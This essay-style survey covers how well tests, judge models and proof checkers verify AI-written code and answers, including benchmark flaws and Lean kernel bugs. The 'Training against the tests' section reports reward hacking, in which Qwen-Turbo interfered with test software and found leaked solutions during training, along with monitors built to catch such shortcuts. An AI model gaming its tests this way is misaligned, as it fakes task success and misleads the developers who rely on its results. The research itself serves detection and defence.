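Wrong rejections are less dangerous than wrong acceptances in ordinary work, because a developer can look at a failed test and see that the test is at fault. Most of the errors made by verifiers that Veritas generated were wrong rejections. But somebody has to spend time checking each failure, and a score based on many unfair failures may rank models by what they have memorized.

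### Would the project's developers accept it?

In an open-source project, *maintainers* review proposed changes and decide which to merge into the official code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 changes by five models. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have refused about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

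METR measured that inconsistency by mixing in 47 human-written changes that the projects had actually merged. The maintainers, who didn't know who had written each change, accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% scored 50%. The adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points lower on average than the models' test scores. The gap looks larger when the scores are converted into the length of task that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes of human work when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers.

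Some of the refused changes didn't fix the reported problem or broke something else. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, so a refusal doesn't always mean that the tests missed a bug. The models had only one attempt, while a human developer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study is more than a year old.

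An earlier METR study made a similar comparison on much larger changes. The human versions averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the newer study. But the earlier study covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the code.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, is designed to score code by the maintainers' standards. Cognition makes the coding agent Devin, so it has a commercial interest in the results. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers created tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. They listed everything that would make them refuse a change. A solution that fails any of these "blockers" scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on how many of the listed qualities it has, some of which are assessed by a judge model.

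In one task, the model had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text as if every line had gone through the function, so the code would pass a test of the program's output. But if somebody later changed the function to save warnings in a file, the file would contain only the first line of each. The maintainer had classed this as a problem that must be fixed before the code could be accepted.

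Cognition also designed the checks to avoid both kinds of test error. Each maintainer tried to get a deliberately bad solution past the checks, then tried to write a good solution that the checks would reject. If a model's solution uses different function names from the ones in the tests, another model can adapt the tests to match. The model being scored must also write its own tests, and these have to fail on the original, unfixed code, since otherwise they would pass whether or not the problem was there.

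Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
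| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores aren't the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. A solution that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share of solutions that clear every blocker must be at least as high as the score, which is 45.5% for Opus 5.5.

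Models that score similarly on one set of checks can be far apart on a more demanding one. On version 1.1, the four lower models in the table are within about three points of one another and at most eight points behind Opus 5.5. On version 2.0, they trail it by 17 to 22 points.

### Passing by luck

A change that passes its tests may still have come from a careless process. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 SWE-bench Verified problems and classed 122 (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent repeated failed attempts without learning from them, undid its own progress, never checked its work, or did things in a confused order. The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of the time, but 18.7% of its passes were lucky.

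To judge a run, Sahoo and colleagues combined several other passing runs on the same problem into a map of the routes that had worked. They then scored the run on how much of the map it covered and on the order in which the agent explored, edited and tested the code. The scoring follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model. Two kinds of Lucky Pass were 42 runs in which the agent passed by brute force and 41 in which it seems to have fixed only part of the problem and passed because the tests had gaps.

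Those 41 runs are 3.6% of all passes, but this is only a rough estimate of the share of passes that were incomplete fixes, because the rules use signals such as how much of the usual code the agent edited, which can't establish whether a fix is complete. Another 15 Lucky Passes were valid solutions that took an unusual route, so they probably aren't a concern.

A reviewer who doesn't know whether a change is correct has good reason to care how many failed attempts came before it. Suppose a wrong change has a 10% chance of passing the tests. An agent that tries up to ten unrelated wrong changes, stopping when one passes, has a 1 − 0.9^10 chance of getting one through, or about 65%. SWE-bench prevents this by keeping its tests hidden, but in everyday work agents can usually run a project's tests at any time. A pass is then weaker evidence after ten attempts than after one, and the finished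 code doesn't show how many attempts there were.

### Training against the tests

Training can have a similar effect on a far larger scale. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times, and training makes the behavior in its successful attempts more likely. If success means passing the tests, the model learns to do whatever passes them, whether or not that solves the task. Passing without doing the intended work is called *reward hacking*.

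Weak tests can make this kind of training useless. He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on competition problems. The share of LiveCodeBench problems it solved on the first attempt fell from 38.5% to 37.0% after training with TACO's tests, and rose to 39.4% after training with their own, stronger tests. The difference was clearer with ten attempts at each problem, when the model solved 56.2% before training, 57.1% after training with TACO's tests, and 64.8% after training with the stronger tests.

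The Qwen Team studied how its model Qwen-Turbo behaved while training on real software problems. The team had already removed later versions of the code from each project's history, since these could contain the answer, and had cut off internet access where a task didn't need it. The model still interfered with the software that ran the tests in 8.25% of runs, and in 4.32% it found a copy of the solution, for example in the original developers' fix. Runs where it found the solution passed 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% of all runs and 41.47% of those where it interfered with the testing software, although it may have interfered mostly on problems it was already failing.

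The team then added a monitor that read the record of each run, including the commands, the websites visited and the files opened. When the monitor recognised a shortcut, the model received a lower reward. The team compared training with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. Adding its figures for clean passes and passes with a shortcut gives the total that the tests alone would have reported:

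| Average over three benchmarks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Anyone who looked only at the test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, even though it used a shortcut in about 42% of its passes. The model trained with the monitor passed less often but solved many more problems legitimately.

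The same monitor detected the shortcuts in both training and the final comparison. The model may have learned some shortcuts that the monitor couldn't recognise, so 0.56% is a minimum. The team tried to limit this by having an AI reviewer periodically look for new shortcuts during training, and adding them to the monitor's list.

Simple precautions can block many shortcuts. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for long coding projects, rebuilds each program from its source code before testing it, so an agent can't leave a doctored copy behind. It measures speed and correctness on different inputs, so a function can't store its answers during one check and return them in the other. When an agent has to upgrade software, the benchmark reads the version number from the running program, because the agent could edit the number in a configuration file. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*,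 the FrontierCode benchmark gives a score of zero to any run in which the agent looked up the solution online.

### Can a fixed set of tests keep working?

The Qwen Team argues that no fixed check can remain effective as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their checks. A developer wants a program that does what people intend, but a computer can't measure intentions, so it measures something related, such as whether the tests pass. Some programs pass without doing what people intended. A weak model seldom finds these programs, but a stronger model finds more of them, and training rewards it each time. Eventually it may find so many that a higher score no longer means better programs. Or it may pass nearly every test, in which case the tests can't guide further improvement.

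According to the team, a good check must be easy to run at scale, reflect what users want, and be hard to game. Unit tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to game, but they cover only "a thin layer of intent". Expert reviewers understand what users want and are hard to fool, but there aren't enough of them. Judge models are easy to run at scale and can consider more of what users want, but a model in training can learn to exploit them. When the team trained models to build web pages and had a judge read the code and look at screenshots, the models learned to write longer and longer code because it scored better. This stopped when the team used software to click through each page and had the judge assess what happened.

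The team's experiments support the argument as it applies to tests of ordinary software. In the training run without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high while the number of legitimate solutions fell sharply. SWE-bench Verified also became less useful as models improved, because a growing share of the problems they still failed had faulty tests.

The argument doesn't apply to every check, though. A test of isLeapYear on every year from 1 to 9999 rejects any function that gets one of them wrong. As long as the function can't interfere with the test, a more capable model has nothing to exploit. The team also cites Rice's theorem to support the argument, but the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular program thoroughly.

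The argument also applies mainly to models trained against the tests, because that training selects for mistakes the tests can't detect. If a model makes fewer mistakes for other reasons, passing a fixed set of tests can become better evidence that its code is correct. For example, only about 1% of the strong model's passing programs were wrong. This holds only while the remaining mistakes are as easy to detect as the old ones.

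Rebuilding a check doesn't necessarily require a verifier as capable as the model that wrote the code. The Qwen Team's monitor succeeded largely because it examined how the model had produced its code, which the tests couldn't do. Its rules describe actions such as opening the page with the original fix, and recognising those actions takes much less skill than repairing the software. Noticing a trick that no one has described yet is harder, and the team gave that job to another AI agent.

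## Must a model that checks answers be as capable as the one that wrote them?

Step 2 of the "more intelligent model" argument is that a verifier must be at least as capable as the generator. Researchers can test this by having models of different strengths judge answers already known to be right or wrong, then counting their mistakes. The most dangerous mistake is accepting a wrong answer, and a short calculation shows how much damage a given false acceptance rate does.

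### What an acceptance is worth

Let q be the share of a generator's answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and b the judge's false acceptance rate. Out of all the answers, a share qa are right and accepted, and a share (1 − q)b are wrong and accepted. The probability that an accepted answer is right is therefore

P(right | accepted) = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 70% of the time, then 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.06), or 92%, of the answers the judge accepts are right. On harder problems, where the generator is right only 20% of the time, that share falls to 54%.

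The judge may also make the same mistakes as the generator, such as forgetting a rule about centuries. The table shows the results if these shared mistakes raise b to 60%, or if the judge is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one.

| Share of wrong answers accepted (b) | Generator right 70% of the time | Generator right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92% | 54% |
| 60% | 79% | 28% |
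| 95% | 70% | 20% |

In the last row, the judge adds no information because an accepted answer is no more likely to be right than any other. Lowering b usually helps more than raising a. In the 92% case, raising a until the judge accepted every right answer would leave the figure at 92%, but halving b would raise it to 96%.

### Why more attempts don't help

A team could ask a cheap generator for one answer after another until the judge accepts one. On any single problem, this makes it more likely that the judge will accept something, but it doesn't make the accepted answer more reliable. Let r be the chance that the judge rejects an attempt. The first accepted answer may be a right one on the first attempt, or on the second attempt after one rejection, and so on. If the attempts are independent, the probability that it is right is

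qa + r·qa + r²·qa + … = qa / (1 − r)

The judge accepts each attempt with probability 1 − r, which equals qa + (1 − q)b, where q is the chance that the generator is right, a is the chance that the judge accepts a right answer, and b is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An accepted answer is therefore as likely to be right after several attempts as after one. When the generator is right 20% of the time and the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers, the judge accepts something within ten attempts about 99% of the time, but the accepted answer is right only 54% of the time.

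When problems vary in difficulty, extra attempts make the accepted answers less reliable. Suppose the generator is right 80% of the time on half of a team's problems and 5% of the time on the other half. With one attempt per problem, 78% of the accepted answers are right. If the team retries each problem until the judge accepts an answer, that falls to 57.5%, because most of the additional accepted answers are to the hard problems.

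*Inference Scaling FLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed this with real programs. The researchers had several models write at least 50 programs for each of a set of short programming tasks, and used the tasks' ordinary tests as the verifier. They then ran the programs that passed on a much larger set of hidden tests. The weaker a model was, the more of its passing programs were wrong. Some models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

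Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile programs. But a weaker model also writes correct programs less often (a lower q), and that alone would raise the share of wrong programs among those that pass.

They also accounted for the harm done by wrong programs. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. When wrong programs were harmful enough, the best number was zero, because using the model at all did more harm than good.

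Those models are now old, but the limit follows from arithmetic and applies to any generator with an imperfect verifier. It disappears only when b is zero, as with a proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof. Later researchers therefore tried to get better verdicts without using much compute. *Variation in Verification* mentions one example, Weaver, which combines several weak verifiers to approximate a strong one.

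### Stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to catch

*Variation in Verification* measured how a and b change with the difficulty of the problem and the strength of both models. Fourteen open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, each solved problems and judged the others' solutions without seeing the correct answers. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language.

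On harder problems, judges rejected more of the right answers, while b showed no clear trend. One likely reason for the added rejections is that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. If the judge's own solution is wrong, it will reject a right answer because the two don't match.

The generator's strength had a large effect on b. When judging mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, so the difference wasn't simply due to the stronger model failing on harder problems. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, which a judge can notice. A strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so its wrong solution reads like a correct one.

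Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and the generator is right 70% of the time. If the share of wrong answers the judge accepts rises from 32% to 83%, the chance that an accepted answer is right falls from 87% to 73%, only three points higher than for an unchecked answer. In practice a stronger generator is also right more often, so its accepted answers may still be more reliable than a weaker generator's, but almost all of that reliability comes from the generator.

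This supports step 2, since a judge that is adequate for one generator may be nearly useless for a better one. The results for stronger judges are more mixed. The study scored judges by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Guessing scores 50%. The score rose steadily with the judge's own ability to solve problems when the problems were of medium difficulty, but it levelled off at about 65% on hard mathematics problems.

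The study also used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters, keeping only the solutions that each judge accepted. GPT-4o's advantage was largest on medium-difficulty problems with weak or middling generators. It almost vanished on very easy or very hard problems and on solutions from strong generators. In those cases neither judge helped much, as filtering with either one raised the share of correct answers by at most about ten percentage points.

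### Checking proofs by stronger models

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models on harder material. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to recent problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps as right or wrong. They counted a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake or lacked a proper justification.

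Pandit and colleagues asked 29 models to judge the same steps. The weaker ones accepted nearly everything. Judging by its scores, GPT-4.1, for example, accepted about 98% of the right steps and 86% of the wrong ones. GPT-5 was the best judge, with a balanced accuracy of 87%. Models that were better at solving hard mathematics problems were generally better judges, which suggests that a judge needs some minimum of that ability.

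There were exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote more than a third of the solutions but scored only 71% as a judge, while gpt-oss-20B, an open model with just 20 billion parameters, scored 75%.

The three generators also judged their own solutions. On almost every problem, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the best generators. But a judge can beat the generator's score while missing most mistakes. Suppose six of the ten steps in a solution are right. A judge that accepts every step agrees with the experts on six of them, which matches the generator's score. If it also catches one of the four mistakes, it scores seven.

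*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models of very different sizes, four open models plus GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as judges of proofs of competition problems. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly all of the difference was in how often the models accepted flawed proofs. The open models accepted about 13 percentage points more of them, but rejected correct proofs at almost the same rate as the other two.

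The open models often failed as judges in one of two ways. Sometimes they repeated the proof's flawed reasoning and approved it. At other times they filled a gap in the proof with their own argument without detecting the gap. One remedy used this second tendency by telling the judge to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial.

Naik and colleagues used a coding agent to search for more such instructions. With a set of 12, the open model GPT-OSS-120B caught 137 of 140 known errors, compared with 108 for the strictest single instruction. These strict instructions also rejected many correct proofs, so the researchers built a second set for everyday use. With this set, the judge is called 12 times, and a proof is accepted only if at least 8 verdicts are favourable. On one collection of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than either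 of the larger models achieved with a single prompt.

So the small model already had most of the mathematical ability it needed but lacked a good procedure. Finding one needed outside help, because the agent refined the instructions against the 140 errors that another model had marked using the correct proofs. Somebody would have to do similar work before a small model could judge diagnoses this way.

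### Questions that the judge can't answer

Other studies find that a model judges answers better when it can answer the question itself. *No Free Labels* (2025) had experts write correct answers to 160 business and finance questions and corrected the reference answers of an older benchmark. A model's ability to answer a question significantly affected how well it judged other models' answers to it.

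Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, explain this with a simple model. Suppose a judge who has no reference answer solves the question privately and accepts any answer that matches its own. Let c be the chance that the judge is right and k the number of possible answers. The judge accepts a right answer whenever it has found the right answer too, so a = c. It accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong answers, then

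b = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

With four options, a judge that is right 70% of the time picks each wrong option 10% of the time on average. If the judge is right only 25% of the time, it picks each wrong option as often as the correct one, on average, and its verdict is worthless. Chen and colleagues found that judges did no better than chance on research-level mathematics, where they could solve hardly any of the problems, but were usable on factual questions and graduate-level science.

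The model covers only questions with a single right answer and a judge that has no outside evidence. Where an easy check exists, such as testing whether the units in a calculation agree, a judge can do better than its solving ability suggests. In *Networks of Networks* (2024), for example, GPT-4o correctly factored products of two three-digit primes 3.7% of the time, but correctly judged proposed factorisations 90% of the time. With ten attempts and GPT-4o as the judge, the success rate rose to 36.6%.

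With three attempts by GPT-4 Turbo, the same method added more than eight percentage points in abstract algebra and formal logic, but nothing in geography or world religions. A judge can recheck a step in a derivation, but it can't work out from an answer which country a river runs through if it doesn't already know.

Models can still recognise some facts that they can't recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to tell true statements from false ones before they could produce the answers. The geography questions were multiple choice, so models could already answer them by recognising the right option, which may be why adding a judge didn't help.

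Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on a changed version of each fact. The models gave the new answer when asked, but as judges they accepted both the new answer and the old one. Software changes often, so a judge that relies on memory could plausibly approve code written for an outdated version of a library. Compiling the code against the current version would catch many such mistakes without relying on the judge's memory.

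### Judges that make the same mistakes

In the model used by Chen and colleagues, b depends on how often the judge and the generator make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models do this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions. In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

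If the judge that is right 70% of the time does no worse on the questions the generator got wrong, it is wrong on 30% of them. If it repeats the generator's mistake in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, b is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%, instead of 10%. But models tend to get the same questions wrong. If the judge is wrong on 60% of the questions the generator got wrong, b is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%.

Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Choosing a judge from a different model family is therefore sensible, but it may not help much.

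Shared mistakes also explain part of *self-preference*, the tendency of judge models to favour their own output. Kim and colleagues treated one model's answers as correct and scored other models against them. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company. The judge never read the other models' explanations, so a familiar style can't have swayed it. The method also understated the accuracy of models better than the judge, because it marked them wrong whenever they correctly answered a question the judge had missed.

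A judge that reads the full answer may favour its own work for other reasons. In the experiment by Pandit and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of its own correct steps but only 85% of GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the mistakes in its own solutions than in the other models'. Self-preference could explain both results, but GPT-5 also found Gemini's mistakes the hardest to catch, so at least some of them must have been subtle. Testing a judge for self-preference therefore requires a second judge's verdicts on the same answers.

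A second judge adds little protection if it tends to accept the same wrong answers as the first. Suppose two judges each accept 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and a team uses an answer only if both accept it. If the judges' mistakes are independent, both accept only 4% of wrong answers. With a generator that is right 70% of the time, 98% of the answers they both accept are right. But if the second judge accepts 80% of the wrong answers that the first accepted, that share falls to about 93%, compared with 92% for one judge alone.

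*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that cheaper, faster "decision models" tended to make the same errors as language models, even though the two are different kinds of judge. Replacing the language models with their makers' more expensive versions didn't change that, and combining the two kinds of judge brought only small gains. Some of the shared errors may not have been errors, because the human raters had disagreed with each other about some items or followed unwritten conventions.

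All of this should apply less to code than to multiple-choice questions, because a program can be wrong in countless ways and two models are unlikely to write the same wrong program by chance. They can still misread a requirement in the same way.

### Judging code and the work of agents

A model that checks code can predict whether a program is correct by reading it, or write tests and run them. *Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, found that both methods do worse on harder problems, and that combining them worked consistently better than using either alone. Tests were also more accurate and more varied when the model wrote them one after another, with the earlier ones in view, than when it wrote each separately. That should reduce the number of tests that miss the same bugs.

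Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, got better verdicts from existing models without further training. A model used as a judge usually gives a whole-number score, so many competing solutions tie. Kwok and colleagues instead average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If it assigns 70% to a 4 and 30% to a 5, they record 4.3. They also score different criteria separately and repeat the evaluation. Each of these changes improved the judge's accuracy.

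Using these scores to choose among several attempts gave results of 86.5% on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The method is designed to pick the best attempt, which is easier than deciding whether an attempt is good enough to use. If every attempt has the same security flaw, the method will still pick one of them.

The clearest evidence against step 2 comes from *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), a study of what judges can see. The study used 100 tasks that a Claude Opus 4.8 agent had carried out as a personal assistant. Human annotators had marked whether the agent met each of 2,586 criteria, and it had failed about 30%.

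In one task, the user asked the agent to track a month's spending and update a savings report. The agent replied, in effect, that it was done. One criterion was that the report's total for Amazon purchases should match the account data. The report listed $1,147, but the account data the agent had retrieved showed $1,832.48. A judge of any ability could miss the discrepancy if it saw only the reply.

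Sanayei and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI data company Scale AI, built a verifier called Sauron that looks for such evidence. An investigating model searches the record of the agent's actions and the final state of its files, and must give the location of the evidence for each claim it makes. A separate check retrieves that evidence and rejects the claim if the evidence doesn't support it. Sauron accepts only verdicts based on claims that passed this check.

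The researchers ran Sauron and four other verifiers on eight models. The percentages below are calculated from their error counts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the eight, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a lightweight model.

| Judge | Unmet criteria wrongly accepted | Met criteria wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reading only the agent's reply | 17% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, using Sauron | 8% | 4% |
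| GPT-5.6 Sol, using Sauron | 3% | 2% |

Luna with the evidence made far fewer mistakes than Sol without it. Sol was still the better judge when both had the same evidence, so ability mattered, but less than access to the evidence. Judging all 100 tasks using Sauron cost $7.80 with Luna and $298 with Sol.

Step 2 is therefore false as a general rule. A lightweight model can check much of a stronger agent's work if it can look up what the agent did and has a list of what to look for. In this study, people had written that list in advance, which nobody has done for a new incident. Step 2 comes closest to being true when the judge can compare an answer only with its own attempt at the question. An engineer puts a second model in that position by asking it whether a diagnosis "sounds right" without giving it the telemetry.

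Access to the records wasn't enough. Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in 637 further cases and paired each with a clean version. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. Gandalf, a rival system, caught 74% and raised false alarms on 7% when given the full record of the agent's actions. It did badly on "silent write failures", where a tool reports that it has saved something but the final state doesn't contain it. Gandalf had both the tool's report and the final state, but it still raised the alarm slightly more often on clean versions than on faulty ones, because it had to compare the two to find the fault.

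The researchers also switched off parts of Sauron to see which mattered. The full system scored 0.96 on F1, which here combines the share of failures it caught with the share of its objections that were justified. Removing the record of the agent's actions lowered the score by 0.15, and removing the separate check on claims lowered it by 0.03.

On a benchmark of real agent errors, Sauron running on the mid-priced GPT-5.6 Terra beat two other judges running on GPT-5.6 Sol on every measure, at about half the cost. In the larger of the benchmark's two collections, Sauron located 77% of the errors that people had marked, compared with 55% for the better of the other two judges. Locating these errors resembles finding where an investigation went wrong, so this may be the most relevant result for root-cause analysis. But the benchmark's agents were answering research questions and fixing code,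 and the study did not test judging diagnoses of live incidents.

### Reference answers and extra computation

When the correct answer is already known, giving it to the judge usually helps a great deal. In one experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge with no help had a balanced accuracy of 0.645. This rose to 0.852 when the judge received the source material and to 0.919 when it received the correct answer instead. Part of the last gain arises because a right answer mostly repeats the one the judge was given.

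A reference answer can also mislead the judge. In another experiment, the judge had to find errors in summaries of news articles. It scored 0.565 with neither the article nor a reference summary, and slightly worse, 0.552, with only a good human-written summary as a reference. The judge treated accurate sentences as errors when they mentioned facts that the reference left out. When it had both the article and the reference, it seemed to rely mostly on the reference.

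*AgentJudgeBench*, which tests judges on agents' use of software tools, found a similar effect in two strong models. Showing them the correct answer lowered their agreement with the benchmark's scoring by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

An incident diagnosis or a program can be correct in several ways, so a judge given a single reference answer may reject a correct answer that differs from it. For code, running the program and the reference solution on the same inputs and comparing their outputs avoids this problem.

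Extra computation helps in some cases. In the experiments by Pandit and colleagues, letting gpt-oss-120B reason for longer raised its score from 61 to 75 on a scale that penalises judges for accepting everything. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. Voting cancels out mistakes that vary between attempts, but it can't correct a judge that overlooks the same gap every time. Repeated evaluation did help Kwok and colleagues, who averaged fine-grained scores, where random variation can decide which of two similar solutions ranks first. It also helped Naik and colleagues, who varied the instructions so that the judge looked for different things.

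More reasoning doesn't always help a judge. *AgentJudgeBench* found that asking judges to reason step by step had a negligible effect, while structured scoring criteria raised their agreement with the benchmark by up to 6.5 percentage points. The judges also reached a ceiling, set mainly by task difficulty, that greater model ability alone couldn't overcome.

### Finding out how good a judge is

To use the acceptance formula, a team needs to know a and b for its own judge and generator. Published figures often report how frequently a judge agrees with people, which can be misleading. If 90% of a generator's answers are right, a judge that accepts everything agrees with a perfect human reviewer 90% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgements and found that raw agreement systematically overstates how well judges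 tell good answers from bad.

Chen and colleagues point out that a judge could score better than chance while ignoring the answers. Generators get easy questions right more often than hard ones, so the judge could just approve answers to questions that look easy. To rule this out, they compare the judge's scores for right and wrong answers to the same question.

The figures also go out of date. Since b rises with the strength of the generator, a team that switches to a better generator has to measure b again on new answers that somebody has checked. The team could save some labour by having the judge mark most of these answers and correcting for its known biases. However, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (ICLR 2025) proves that when the goal is to estimate a model's accuracy and the judge is no more accurate than that model, no correction method can reduce the number of human-checked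 answers by more than half.

A team that would otherwise need 1,000 checked answers still needs at least 500. It may be able to look up recorded solutions for competition problems, but for diagnoses it needs 500 incidents whose causes engineers have established. The Volvo experts disagreed even about incidents whose fixes they had seen.

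## What can a model supply with its code so that a weaker checker can judge it?

A judge model's false acceptance rate changes with the model that generates the code, so teams have to keep measuring it. They can avoid this if someone supplies a certificate, which a simple program checks in the same way no matter who wrote it. For code, the certificate can be a proof that the code is correct or an input that makes it fail.

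### How a simple program checks a proof

This is a proof that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even:

1. a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n (definition of "even").
2. a + b = 2m + 2n (substitution from line 1).
3. a + b = 2(m + n) (distributive law).
4. a + b is even (definition of "even").

Each line names the rule that justifies it, so a program can check the line by comparing its symbols with the pattern the rule allows. If line 3 ended in 2(m + 2n), the symbols wouldn't fit the distributive law, and the program would reject the proof. The check doesn't depend on why the author chose these steps, and the program couldn't have produced them itself. A longer proof needs more comparisons, but they are no harder.

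Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, works roughly this way. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes its *kernel*, a small trusted component that must check every proof before Lean users treat it as valid. Whoever writes the proof can find it by any method, including asking a model, because the kernel checks only the finished proof.

Proofs that a machine can check are harder to write. As Anthropic explains in its account of a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Lean requires every step, including the many obvious ones that proofs for human readers skip. Claude wrote that 13-million-line proof in 11 days, so capable models can now do the extra work that used to make such proofs impractical.

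The classification of finite simple groups is an even larger case. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing one after another always gives a transformation in the collection, and each can be undone. Simple groups can't be broken down into smaller factors, and the theorem gives a complete list of the finite ones. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the human proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the proof in 24 days as about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

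Someone reading a line a second without sleeping would need about 500 days to read the Lean proof, and would understand very little at that speed. Lean's kernel checked every step. While translating the proof, Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where it had to depart from the published record. In the most substantial case, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps, and takes another route. Experts had relied on these published articles for decades. The kernel has no mathematical insight, yet it held the agents to a stricter standard than human referees had managed, which is hard to reconcile with step 2 of the "more intelligent model" argument.

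### Can the proof checker be wrong?

A proof checker's false acceptance rate is zero only if the checker itself has no bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, that he had produced with AI and that Lean's kernel accepted. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to a missing check in the kernel. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug.

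Lean users can also recheck a proof with an independent program, but one of these, nanoda, had accepted the false disproof too. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) cites this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checking. Its author knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a main kernel had missed, and compares storing proofs for rechecking to towing a spare car everywhere. De Moura, who created Lean, points out that the false disproof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each checker, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, so only people with an outdated copy were exposed. That seems a fair defence, but it means independent checkers protect only users who keep them up to date.

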